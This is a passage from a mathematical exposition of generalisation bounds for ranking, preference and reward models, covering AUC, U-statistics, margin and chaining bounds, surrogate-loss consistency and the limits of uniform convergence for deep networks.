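Usunier and colleagues bound the complexity through the length of the weight vector, but we can also count patterns. Since each group has its own supremum, Massart's lemma needs only the number of patterns on one group. Write k for the size of the smaller class. Let N_k be the earlier cell count for k tie hyperplanes, one for each pair in a group. If we break ties as before, linear rules produce at most N_k patterns on the group. The centred form of the lemma then limits the gap, for all rules together, to

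$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N_k}{k}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2k}} .$$

In the example, k is 100 and ln N_k is 29.0, so the bound is 0.76 + 0.12 = 0.88. The bound is valid, but with an empirical AUC of 0.95 it guarantees an AUC of only 0.07 on new items. Reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 18,500 positives and at least as many negatives.

The bound is the same with 100 negatives as with 10,000. This is slightly too pessimistic, because the extra negatives reduce the standard deviation of the useless rule's empirical AUC from 0.041 to 0.029. Adding more than 10,000 barely lowers it further.

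Zhang and Amini give an AUC bound in which the empirical risk is the share of misordered pairs and the complexity term is proportional to the greatest allowed length of w. This can't be right, because shrinking w makes the complexity term as small as we like without changing any ranking. Usunier and colleagues' own theorem uses a surrogate loss on the training pairs, which does change when w shrinks.

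### Averages over all pairs

If items have real-valued labels, such as prices or exam marks, any two items with different labels can be compared. In *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis study the rule that misorders the fewest training pairs. The share of misordered pairs is a U-statistic, which is an average of a function over all pairs of independent items.

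Hoeffding showed how to rewrite such an average. Four items a, b, c and d have six pairs, and there are three ways to divide the items into disjoint pairs: ab and cd, ac and bd, or ad and bc. The average over all six pairs equals the average of the three smaller averages. With m items, each smaller average covers ⌊m/2⌋ disjoint pairs, meaning m/2 rounded down. The supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema, so the largest gap over all pairs obeys the same bounds as the largest gap over ⌊m/2⌋ independent pairs. For the rule ŵ with the lowest empirical risk, this leads with probability at least 1 − δ to

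$$R(\hat w)-\inf_w R(w)\le 4\,\mathbb E\,\mathrm{Rad}_{\lfloor m/2\rfloor}+4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m-1}},$$

where the complexity is that of ⌊m/2⌋ disjoint pairs. For linear rules, the pattern count on those pairs bounds it.

This approach works poorly on imbalanced data if we apply it to the whole pool. The 10,100 items in the example give 5,050 disjoint pairs and a bound of 0.177 on the gap in R. But R also averages over pairs with equal labels, which can't be misordered. If positives make up 1/101 of the population, a random pair has different labels about 2 percent of the time. Dividing by that share turns 0.177 into a bound of 9.0 on the AUC gap. Shuffling positives and negatives separately avoids this, and gives 100 disjoint positive–negative pairs and the same bound of 0.88 as the groups.

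| Method in the example | Effective sample size | Logarithm of pattern count | Bound on AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs as if independent (invalid) | 1,000,000 | 112.2 | 0.016 |
| Rank-shatter coefficient | 99 | 145.9 | 3.5 |
| Independent groups | 100 | 29.0 | 0.88 |
| U-statistic over the whole pool | 5,050 | 64.6 | 9.0 |

Clémençon and colleagues point out that their first bound would hold just as well if we discarded all but ⌊m/2⌋ disjoint pairs. To benefit from the other pairs, they split the U-statistic into two random parts. One is an average over single items of how the rule does when it compares that item with a random one. The other is a remainder whose standard deviation shrinks like 1/m instead of 1/√m. For a class with VC dimension V, they prove that the excess risk over the best possible rule of any kind is at most twice that of the best rule in the class plus

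$$C\left(\frac{V\ln(m/\delta)}{m}\right)^{1/(2-\alpha)} .$$

The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly the variance of the single-item part falls as a rule approaches the best possible one. The rate improves from about 1/√m at α = 0 to about 1/m at α = 1. In bipartite ranking, any α below 1 is allowed if the items' probabilities of being positive are spread out with a bounded density. The same argument with disjoint pairs alone would require these probabilities to differ by at least a fixed amount, which is possible only if they take separate values. The constant C is unspecified, so the theorem gives a rate but not a numerical bound. Because of the factor of 2, the theorem helps only when the class contains a nearly optimal rule.

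### Other rank measures and other kinds of dependence

The AUC gives every position in the ranking equal importance, while users of a search engine care mostly about the top. Clémençon, Limnios and Vayatis (2021), in *Concentration Inequalities for Two-Sample Rank Processes with Application to Bipartite Ranking*, study a family of measures that sum φ(rank/(m + 1)) over the positives, where the lowest score has rank 1 and φ is an increasing function. With φ(u) = u, the sum is the AUC up to scaling and an additive constant. A φ that rises steeply near 1 emphasises the top. These sums are generally not averages over pairs, because each rank depends on all the items. Clémençon et al. approximate them by sums of independent terms and obtain bounds for scoring rules of finite VC dimension.

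Recent papers extend the graph methods to other data. *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) uses the chromatic number for predictions about networks, where neighbouring examples overlap. *Sharper Risk Bound for Multi-Task Learning with Multi-Graph Dependent Data* (2025) allows each task its own dependency graph and accounts for the variance of the losses. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Graph Convolutional Networks on Inductive Node Classification* (2025) allows examples that are neither independent nor identically distributed. For ranking, *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) studies the search for better designs using a fixed set of past measurements. Like Agarwal and colleagues, it applies McDiarmid's inequality to the underlying examples instead of the pairs.

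### Human preference data

Reward models learn from comparisons that may share prompts, answers or raters, but theoretical work often assumes they don't. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) draws a new prompt for every comparison, and the bound in *VRM* (2026) assumes independent comparisons from one distribution.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts with 9 answers each, and a rater compares all 36 pairs of answers to each prompt. If the 36,000 comparisons were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the error in the measured accuracy of a reward model fixed in advance at 0.007, with 95% confidence. For accuracy on new prompts, each prompt's list of answers counts as one observation, so the bound is 0.043.

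Recurring raters can reduce the effective sample size further. If 20 raters each judge 50 of the 1,000 prompts and the model should also agree with new raters, there are only 20 independent groups of judgements and the error is 0.30. Having every rater judge every prompt doesn't solve this, because prompts and raters then form a grid, as positives and negatives do, and the effective sample size is the smaller count, which is still 20. If only these 20 raters' opinions matter, we can treat the raters as fixed and use the 1,000 prompts as the sample size.

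Repeated comparisons are more useful for estimating the quality of answers already in the dataset. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) considers K answers to one prompt, with the same number of annotations for each pair. An estimator that gives each answer a single reward can pool the K − 1 comparisons involving that answer. Its error bound is smaller by a factor of order √K than the bound for an estimator that learns each pair separately. This gain depends on the preferences having no cycles. It also concerns only the noise in judgements of known answers, so repeated comparisons don't replace new prompts.

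The number of raters per comparison also matters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a set of reward models so that the share voting for an answer matches the share of people who prefer it. With five independent raters and an evenly divided public, the observed share has a standard deviation of 0.22. Even a perfectly calibrated set of models therefore has a positive expected loss on these labels, although minimising that loss is still a sound way to train.

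New comparisons must also resemble the training comparisons. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained linear reward models on a language model's fixed features, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback. The connectivity between training and test comparisons helped explain accuracy, even after accounting for reward margins. But the most accurate model was the one trained on UltraFeedback itself, which had much larger margins than SHP, the best-connected dataset.

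## Is counting orderings tight, and when do bounds based on norms and margins do better?

For linear rules, the bound from counting orderings is nearly tight in the worst case. No training method can guarantee an excess risk below a constant times √(d/n), and the counting bound is larger only by a constant factor and the square root of a logarithm. Bounds based on the length of the weight vector and the gaps between scores don't depend on d, so they can be smaller when a rule has many features but gives most pairs clearly different scores.

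### What no training method can avoid

Suppose each list has two candidates, so ranking it takes a single comparison. There are d equally common kinds of query, and the two candidates in a query of kind j differ only in feature j, so the rule's order for that kind depends only on the sign of the weight w_j. For each kind, judges prefer the candidate with the higher value of that feature with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, and the learner has to find out which.

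The training set contains about n/d comparisons of each kind, so the observed share of judges who prefer that candidate has a standard deviation of about ½√(d/n). If ε is no larger than this, the sample majority often favours the wrong candidate. With 10,000 lists, 10 features and ε = 0.012, this happens for about 22 percent of kinds. Each mistake raises the risk on that kind by 2ε, so the average excess risk is about 0.0054. If every kind is equally likely to lean either way, no method can do better than following the majority. The worst choice of ε gives an excess risk of about 0.17√(d/n) when n is much larger than d.

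For these lists, we can find the best-matching rule by choosing the sign of each weight separately, which gives a Rademacher complexity of about √(d/(2πn)), or 0.013 in the example. The hyperplane count gives an upper bound of 0.060 for any 10,000 comparisons with 10 features, which is less than five times the largest complexity such comparisons can have.

### Removing the logarithm by chaining

Massart's lemma treats all loss vectors alike, even though many of them differ on only a few lists. Chaining takes these small differences into account. The distance between two loss vectors is their root-mean-square difference over the n lists. We choose a few vectors so that every loss vector is within 1/2 of one of them, then a larger set for distance 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. Each loss vector is then a coarse approximation plus a series of corrections, the k-th of size about 2^(−k).

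We apply Massart's lemma to each level separately. By a theorem that David Haussler published in 1995, a class of 0/1 losses with VC dimension V needs at most

$$e(V+1)\left(\frac{2e}{\varepsilon^2}\right)^{V}$$

vectors at distance ε. This number doesn't depend on n. Level k therefore contributes about 2^(−k)√(kV/n) to the complexity, and the sum over all levels is a constant times √(V/n). For comparisons V is d, so the upper and lower bounds now have the same order.

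However, the constants are large. Tewari and Chaudhuri use a version in which ten times an integral over ε replaces the sum. For 10,000 comparisons with 10 features, its upper bound on the complexity is above 0.4, even with centred losses, while the plain count gives 0.060. The plain count gives the smaller bound until n exceeds 10^180.

For longer lists, chaining removes ln n but not ln r, as the following example shows. Suppose 16 documents are equally spaced around a circle, with their two coordinates as features, so the document whose direction is closest to that of w ranks first. The documents are numbered from 0 to 15 in binary, and four queries share them. In query i, a document is relevant if its i-th binary digit is 0. As w turns through a full circle, the losses for the top document run through all 16 patterns on the four queries. Ten features allow five separate circles, and therefore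 every pattern on 20 queries.

If each of these queries appears 500 times among 10,000 lists, the complexity is about 0.018. In the earlier example, with 20 candidates per list, counting orderings gave 0.077. This construction shows that a term of order √(d ln r/n) is unavoidable for some order-based losses.

### Faster rates with few errors or little noise

For 0/1 losses, the faster rate for rules without training errors extends from finite classes to infinite ones. If such a rule has a population risk of at least ε, it makes at least nε/2 errors on a ghost sample about half the time or more. Random swaps between the two samples leave all of these errors in the ghost sample with probability at most 2^(−nε/2). A union bound over the patterns on the combined lists then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule without training errors satisfies

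$$R(w)\le\frac2n\log_2\frac{2N_{2n}}{\delta}.$$

In the worked example this is 0.037, compared with 0.166 from the general theorem. If the rule makes a few errors, the rate lies between 1/√n and 1/n, because a 0/1 loss with a small mean also has a small variance. Tewari and Chaudhuri prove a similar result for smooth surrogate losses. Their bound on the excess loss shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithms, if the best rule in the class has zero expected loss.

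A rule can also be learned quickly from judges who disagree, if their preferences aren't close to even. The lower bound above relied on preferences split about 51 to 49. If at least 75 percent of judges agreed on every kind of query, 1,000 comparisons would almost certainly reveal the majority preference. Under such a condition, called Massart noise, the excess risk of the rule with the fewest training errors falls like d/n, up to a logarithmic factor, if the class contains the best possible rule.

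### A bound that doesn't depend on the number of features

The pattern count is the same whether a rule separates two candidates by 0.001 or by 10. To use the size of the gap, let xᵢ be the features of the better candidate in comparison i minus those of the worse one. The better candidate's lead is ⟨w, xᵢ⟩, and the order is right if the lead is positive. Allow only weight vectors of length at most B, and let R be an upper limit on the length of the differences xᵢ. (R(w) is still the population risk.)

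The complexity of the leads has a short bound, which Bandeira and colleagues prove as follows. For given signs, the best w points in the same direction as the sum of the σᵢxᵢ, so

$$\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{\|w\|\le B}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\langle w,x_i\rangle=\frac Bn\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ix_i\Big\|\le\frac Bn\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|^2}\le\frac{BR}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first inequality holds because an average length is at most the square root of the average squared length. When we expand the square, the terms that contain a product of two independent random signs average to zero. The bound doesn't depend on the number of features, so it holds even for kernel methods with infinitely many features.

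To get from leads to losses we use Talagrand's contraction lemma. In symbols, with L as the limit on how fast each loss function φᵢ can change,

$$\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_f\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\varphi_i(f(x_i))\le L\;\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_f\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i).$$

The proof replaces one φᵢ at a time. Fix all signs except the last, and write U(f) for the part of the sum that they determine. Averaging over the last sign gives

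$$\tfrac12\sup_{f,g}\big[U(f)+U(g)+\varphi_n(f(x_n))-\varphi_n(g(x_n))\big]\le\tfrac12\sup_{f,g}\big[U(f)+U(g)+L\,|f(x_n)-g(x_n)|\big].$$

Exchanging f and g leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so we can drop the absolute value. This gives the same average with L·f(xₙ) in place of φₙ(f(xₙ)).

The 0/1 loss jumps at zero, so we replace it with a ramp. The ramp loss Φ_ρ is 1 when the lead is zero or negative, falls in a straight line to 0 at a lead of ρ, and stays at 0 beyond that. Its slope is at most 1/ρ, and it is never smaller than the 0/1 loss. The general theorem then says that with probability at least 1 − δ, every w of length at most B satisfies

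$$R(w)\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Phi_\rho(\langle w,x_i\rangle)+\frac{2BR}{\rho\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Multiplying every weight by 10 multiplies both B and the leads by 10, so only the ratio BR/ρ matters. The bound holds for a margin ρ fixed in advance, but a union bound over the values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on lets us choose ρ after seeing the data and loosens the bound only slightly.

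The rate in this bound is also close to the best possible. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, prove an upper bound that matches a 2020 lower bound by Grønlund and colleagues up to constants. Write γ for ρ/(BR). If every training comparison has a lead above ρ, the error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\ln(e\gamma^2n)}{\gamma^2n}+\frac{\ln(e/\delta)}n .$$

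The constant is unspecified. The proof builds on an earlier method that randomly projects the weights and features onto 1/γ² dimensions, up to a logarithmic factor, and rounds the weights to a grid. These steps change most leads by less than half the margin, so a union bound over the finite grid is enough. A large margin lets us count in roughly 1/γ² dimensions instead of d.

### Where the two bounds cross

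For comparisons, the complexity term is √(2 ln N_S/n) from the count and 2BR/(ρ√n) from the norm. The norm term is smaller when

$$\left(\frac{BR}\rho\right)^2<\frac{\ln N_S}2 .$$

A log count of 120 puts the crossing at BR/ρ ≈ 7.7. The next table uses the simple formula for N_S with 10,000 comparisons.

| Features d | ln N_S | Complexity term from the count | Norm term is smaller if BR/ρ is below |
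|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.9 | 0.05 | 2.3 |
| 17 | 120 | 0.15 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 557 | 0.33 | 16.7 |
| 1,000 | 3,301 | 0.81 | 40.6 |

This comparison covers only the complexity terms. The norm bound also replaces the empirical risk with the average ramp loss, which counts a correct comparison as a partial error if its lead is below ρ. If 10 percent of the comparisons are correct with a lead of ρ/2, they add 0.05 to the bound, enough to cancel a modest advantage in the complexity term.

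R may also grow with the number of features. If all d features lie between 0 and 1, the difference between two candidates can have length √d. With 17 features, a rule that gives weight 1 to a single feature has BR = 4.1, so the norm bound is smaller only for margins above 0.53. With 1,000 features, the norm bound's complexity term for this rule is 0.63/ρ.

For such rules, limiting the sum of the absolute weights to B₁ and each entry of xᵢ to R_∞ gives a better bound. Putting all the weight on one feature then attains the supremum. There are 2d ways to choose the feature and the sign of its weight, so Massart's lemma limits the complexity to B₁R_∞√(2 ln(2d)/n). In the example with 1,000 features, this lowers the margin bound's complexity term to 0.078/ρ. Counting orderings for rules with one non-zero weight gives 0.039, but the bound with B₁ also covers rules that spread the same total weight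 over many features.

### Does the bound grow with list length?

For whole lists, a surrogate loss depends on all r scores at once. Tewari and Chaudhuri start from an older bound by Chapelle and Wu, whose main term is

$$3\,G_2\,BR\sqrt{\frac rn},$$

where R now limits the length of each candidate's feature vector and G₂ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change per unit of Euclidean distance between score vectors. The factor √r appears because changing w by a length t can move every score by tR, which moves the score vector by a Euclidean distance of tR√r.

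No single score moves by more than tR, however, so Tewari and Chaudhuri measure the loss's rate of change, G, relative to the largest change in any one score. Their uniform bound has order GBR/√n, with r appearing only in logarithms. The proof pools the nr candidates, as the simpler ordering count did, and covers the scores of all linear rules on this pool with a finite set. At scale ε, the logarithm of the set's size is about (BR/ε)² ln(nr). Longer lists add points to the pool, but this increases the estimate only through ln(nr).

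ListNet, a widely used ranking method, turns the grades and the scores of a list into probabilities and penalises the cross-entropy between them. The gradient with respect to the scores is the difference of two probability vectors, so the absolute values of its entries add up to at most 2 for any list length, and G is at most 2. With BR = 1 and 10,000 lists, suitably regularised training has an expected excess loss of at most 0.06. The older bound's main term is 0.42 for 100 candidates and 1.3 for 1,000, even with the smallest valid constant, G₂ = √2.

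RankSVM, by contrast, adds up a penalty for every pair of a relevant and an irrelevant document. With k relevant documents, G can reach 2k(r − k), which grows like r if k is fixed and like r² if k is a fixed share of the list. Dividing by the number of pairs brings G back to 2, but then the loss no longer bounds the NDCG loss. For example, if the only relevant document among 1,000 comes second, with a score almost tied with the first and well ahead of the rest, the average penalty is about 0.001, while 1 minus NDCG is 0.37.

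Chaudhuri and Tewari (2014), in *Perceptron-like Algorithms and Generalization Bounds for Learning to Rank*, construct a loss that avoids both problems. For each document i, it takes only the worst violation by a less relevant document j, where a violation is max(0, 1 + sⱼ − sᵢ). It then adds these worst violations with weights that sum to at most 1 and are largest for the most relevant documents. G is again at most 2, and the loss is always at least 1 minus NDCG.

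In the search example with documents A, B and C, the loss weights are 0.41, 0.04 and 0. For w = (1, 1), document B scores 0.2 more than A, and the loss is 0.50, compared with a true NDCG loss of 0.20. For w = (2, 1), the order is perfect, but the loss is still 0.33 because A leads B by only 0.2. Multiplying w by 5 reduces this loss to 0 without changing the order, but it also makes the norm limit B in the generalisation bound five times as large.

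### What a small surrogate loss says about the order

The simplest way to relate a surrogate loss to ordering errors is through an inequality that holds on every list. For comparisons, the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−lead)) is at least ln 2 whenever the order is wrong, so a rule with a population logistic loss of 0.2 misorders at most 29 percent of new pairs. The inequality is of little use when judges disagree. If 75 percent of judges prefer the better candidate in every pair, the lowest possible logistic loss is 0.56, which gives a limit of 81 percent, although the best rule disagrees with only 25 percent of judgements.

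Consistency bounds instead compare how far each loss is above its minimum. For the logistic loss, if the class can give every pair its ideal lead, then

$$\text{excess risk}\le\sqrt{2\times\text{excess logistic loss}} .$$

Suppose 55 percent of judges prefer the first of two candidates, but the rule scores the second slightly higher. The rule's logistic loss is then only 0.005 above the minimum, while its risk is 0.10 above the minimum, exactly as the formula allows. If the excess logistic loss shrinks like 1/√n, the formula gives a bound on the excess risk that shrinks only like n^(−1/4).

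Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds*, show that smooth losses typically have square-root bounds, whereas the hinge loss has a linear one. They also prove that smooth losses have linear bounds under Massart noise and intermediate rates under weaker noise conditions. For example, if at least 75 percent of judges agree on every pair, the excess risk is at most 3.8 times the excess logistic loss. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) proposes smooth losses that still have linear rates.

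Mao and colleagues show that a model for bipartite ranking can be trained on single items instead of pairs. If a classifier's logistic loss is within some amount of its minimum, the logistic loss of its scores on positive–negative pairs is within twice that amount of its own minimum. They prove that no such bound holds for the hinge loss.

The norm bound needs a limit B on the length of w, which conflicts with the condition that every pair can have its ideal lead. Suppose B = 1 and the features of two candidates differ by a vector of length 0.01. No rule in the class can separate their scores by more than 0.01. If all judges prefer the first candidate, a rule that puts the second one ahead disagrees with every judge, yet its logistic loss is at most 0.01 above the best in the class.

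Mohri and Zhong (2026) generalise this in *Mind the Gap*. They prove that if a class of scoring rules can't separate some pairs by more than an arbitrarily small amount, no continuous surrogate of the usual kind has a useful consistency bound that holds for every distribution. They apply the theorem to language models trained on human preferences, including by direct preference optimisation, which uses the logistic loss without a separate reward model. If every rule in the class separates every pair by at least γ (and some rules by exactly γ in either direction), the logistic loss has a linear bound with factor 1/γ. But a score that varies continuously with the prompt can't meet this condition if the preferred answer ever changes, because the difference between the two answers' scores must pass through zero.

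Mohri and Zhong therefore subtract γ from the lead inside the loss, so that training penalises correct orders with small leads. Their bound for this loss has an extra term that measures how far the class falls short of the margin. In the example with nearly identical candidates, that term is close to 1, so the shift doesn't produce a useful guarantee for such pairs. It can help on pairs that the class can separate. On a finite set of pairs with consistent preferences, if a model ranks them all correctly, we can make the term as small as we like by scaling up its scores, but the norm B grows in proportion.

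## Why do these bounds say so little about large neural networks?

A large neural network can produce almost every possible ordering pattern on its training lists. The number of patterns is then so large that the bound on the generalisation gap exceeds 1, even if the trained network does well on new data. Training only the last layer helps, but a useful bound can still require tens of millions of comparisons.

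### A linear score on 4,096 features

Take a reward model that keeps a language model's weights frozen, reads off 4,096 features for each answer, and learns only a linear score. (A search reranker can work the same way.) Suppose it learns from 100,000 independent comparisons, each between two answers to a different prompt. Each comparison contributes one tie hyperplane. For 100,000 hyperplanes in 4,096 dimensions, the logarithm of the cell count is about 17,100. With δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is

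$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 17{,}100}{100{,}000}}+0.013\approx 0.60 .$$

Guessing is wrong half the time, so this bound is useless even if the learned score orders every training comparison correctly. The faster rate for rules without training errors barely helps, because it gives a bound of 0.58, which is still above one half.

| Comparisons | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | above 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.60 |
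| 1,000,000 | 0.23 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.09 |
| 50,000,000 | 0.04 |

With at most 4,096 comparisons in general position, the feature differences xᵢ are linearly independent, so we can solve ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ = ±1 for any choice of signs. Every pattern is therefore possible, the complexity is 1/2, and the bound is at least 1. With 8,192 comparisons, exactly half of the 2^8,192 patterns are still possible, and the complexity stays close to 1/2.

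### Where the looseness comes from

Part of the 0.60 arises because Massart's lemma counts neighbouring cells as separate chances to match the random signs, even though they are nearly identical. Two neighbouring cells differ on a single comparison, so their empirical risks differ by at most 0.00001. Chaining corrects this in principle, but its constants are too large to help here.

The bound would be large even if we calculated the complexity exactly. Suppose the differences xᵢ behave like independent Gaussian vectors. For given signs σᵢ, take the weight vector w = σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ. Then w·xᵢ has the sign σᵢ with a probability of about 0.58, because w includes the term σᵢxᵢ. The complexity is therefore at least 0.08, and the Rademacher theorem can't give a bound on the gap smaller than 0.16.

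That remaining looseness comes from weight vectors that training never selects. The class includes the vector that matches random signs, but fitting human judgements does not favour it. The norm bounds remove some of these vectors by limiting the length of w. Even a class containing only the rules that training can select may have a large complexity, because the bound must hold for all of them at once.

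The calculation is valid if the language model learned the features from other text. If we also fine-tuned the network on the same comparisons, the features depend on the training set, and we must count the patterns of every network that fine-tuning could have produced.

### Training the whole network

When training also changes the earlier layers, the count given above for networks applies. The logarithm of the number of patterns then grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers times a further logarithm, so a model with 7 billion weights would need many billions of comparisons for an informative bound.

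With fewer comparisons, even a small network can produce every pattern. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2m + d weights can give m different inputs with d features any outputs at all. Such a network can have the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m v_j\max(\langle a,x\rangle-b_j,\,0).$$

We choose a so that the numbers ⟨a, xᵢ⟩ are all different, sort the inputs by these numbers in increasing order, and place one threshold bⱼ just below each number. The first input then activates only the first hidden unit, the second activates the first two, and so on. We can therefore set v₁ to give the first input the desired output, then set v₂ for the second, and continue through the last input.

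The 100,000 comparisons involve 200,000 answers. A network of this kind on top of the 4,096 frozen features can fit any assignment of scores to these answers with only 404,096 weights.

### Networks that fit random labels

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training might never find them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories. They trained standard networks on the true labels and then on random labels, using the same settings. The table shows their results for training without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or randomly altered images.

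| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Networks fitted CIFAR-10 labels perfectly when random noise replaced the images. On ImageNet, a larger dataset, a network learned 95.2 percent of about a million labels drawn at random from 1,000 categories.

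Any bound that depends only on the network's architecture, the images and the sample size has the same value for true and random labels. The Inception network's generalisation gap is 0.90 with random labels, so such a bound must be at least about 0.90, even though the gap with true labels is only 0.14.

The experiment with random labels is evidence against the idea that training effectively uses only a small part of the class. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if training could reach only a simple set of rules, the gap would be small for random labels too, and the unavoidable errors on new images would also show up as training errors. The Inception network generalised fairly well without explicit regularisation, so that isn't the explanation either. Adding weight decay and random cropping raised its test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 percent.

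### Bounds that grow with more data

The random-label experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the trained weights, because those weights can differ between the two runs. Many researchers developed such bounds, using norms of the weights or the distance of the weights from their initial values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how these bounds change with the sample size. They trained a network with five layers of width 1,024 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, until it classified 99 percent of the training images with a margin of at least 10.

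The test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least like n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the error was 2.7 times smaller and the bounds were at least 4.8 times larger. The bounds grew because their numerators contain the product of the layers' spectral norms (the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector). This product grew in proportion to n, which outweighed the division by √n. Training in this experiment updated the weights after every image. The bounds scaled better with n when the batches were larger.

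### An example where uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a linear problem in which even a class tailored to the training method doesn't help. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and an input with two parts. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part consists of D independent Gaussian numbers with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. Training starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step, which gives

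$$w_{\text{signal}}=2nu,\qquad w_{\text{noise}}=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_{i,\text{noise}} .$$

For a new example, the signal contributes 4 towards the correct label. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D). With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the standard deviation is about 1, so the rule misclassifies about 0.004 percent of new examples. A training example's own noise adds about 32 towards the correct label.

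Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example leaves the signal's contribution at 4 but makes the noise contribute about −32, so the rule misclassifies the entire altered set. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the altered set is as probable as the original. A uniform guarantee may exclude a share δ of training sets, but it must exclude the same sets for all rules. If δ is at most 1/4, at most half of the pairs of original and altered sets contain an excluded set. In a remaining pair, the rule learned from one set has a population risk near 0 but an empirical risk of 1 on the other set.

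Nagarajan and Kolter conclude that any two-sided uniform bound is at least 1 − ε here, even though every rule in the reduced class has a population risk of at most ε. They found the same behaviour in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label, they got an equally probable training set in which the network misclassified every point.

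The failure concerns rules that do worse on a training set than on new data, whereas users of a scoring rule worry about the opposite. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that one-sided bounds can't be shown to fail in this way, since a population risk of at most ε can't exceed the empirical risk by more than ε. This doesn't help the Rademacher theorem, however. The expected deviation in either direction is at most twice the complexity, so the complexity must be close to 1/2 here and the theorem's bound is vacuous.

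Ebtekar and colleagues prove an earlier conjecture that one-sided uniform convergence also fails in a regression problem with many weak features, even though the learned rule approaches the best possible one.

### Replies in defence of uniform convergence

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a substitute for the learned rule. If ŵ is the learned rule and q the substitute, the gap of ŵ splits into three parts:

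$$[R(\hat w)-R(q)]+[R(q)-\hat R(q)]+[\hat R(q)-\hat R(\hat w)] .$$

The substitute must come from a class for which uniform convergence holds, which bounds the middle part. We must use other arguments to show that the first and last parts are small, or at least known. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, we could set the noise weights to zero. The resulting rule makes no errors, and its population risk differs from the original rule's by only 0.00004.

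Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this substitute and objected that a bound for it doesn't fully explain why the original rule generalises. Negrea and colleagues accept that uniform convergence explains only one of the three parts. In linear regression, their substitute is the rule that training would have learned from labels without noise. Calculating the other two parts requires detailed knowledge of the data's distribution, which is available in such linear regression models but not for a language model.

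Another defence is to consider only rules that fit the training data exactly, as the faster rate for rules without errors does. This excludes the troublesome combinations in the noise example, because the rule learned from one set doesn't fit the altered set. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, prove a bound of this kind for linear regression with Gaussian features. Let T be the expected squared length of the feature vector. With high probability, every w of length at most B that fits the training data exactly has an expected squared error of at most

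$$(1+\gamma)\,\frac{B^2T}{n},$$

where γ shrinks as n grows. The bound can be tight even when the labels contain noise with standard deviation σ. If the features spread over far more than n directions, the shortest exact fit has a length of about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T), where w* is the true weight vector. Using this length as B gives a limit of about

$$\Big(\sigma+\|w^*\|\sqrt{T/n}\Big)^2 .$$

For σ = 1, ‖w*‖ = 1 and T/n = 0.01, the bound is 1.21, and no rule can have an expected squared error below 1. A fit that memorises all the noise can therefore be nearly optimal, and this can be proved with a uniform bound. An extra factor of 2 would have made the bound too loose to show this. But the proof depends on Gaussian features and squared error, so it doesn't cover order-based losses or deep networks.

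### Testing the measures on thousands of networks

A bound that is too large might still show which of two networks generalises better. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested how well 40 complexity measures rank networks by generalisation. They used every combination of three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, which gave 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10. Repetitions and a second dataset brought the total to over 10,000. For each measure, they computed Kendall's rank correlation with the generalisation gap, which is 1 if the measure puts the networks in the right order, −1 if it reverses the order, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

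| Measure | Correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Bound on the VC dimension | −0.25 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.54 |
| Path norm (combines the weights along every path through the network) | 0.37 |
| Sharpness (sensitivity of the training error to changes in the weights, relative to their size) | 0.48 |
| The true gap with random noise of 0.02 added | 0.71 |

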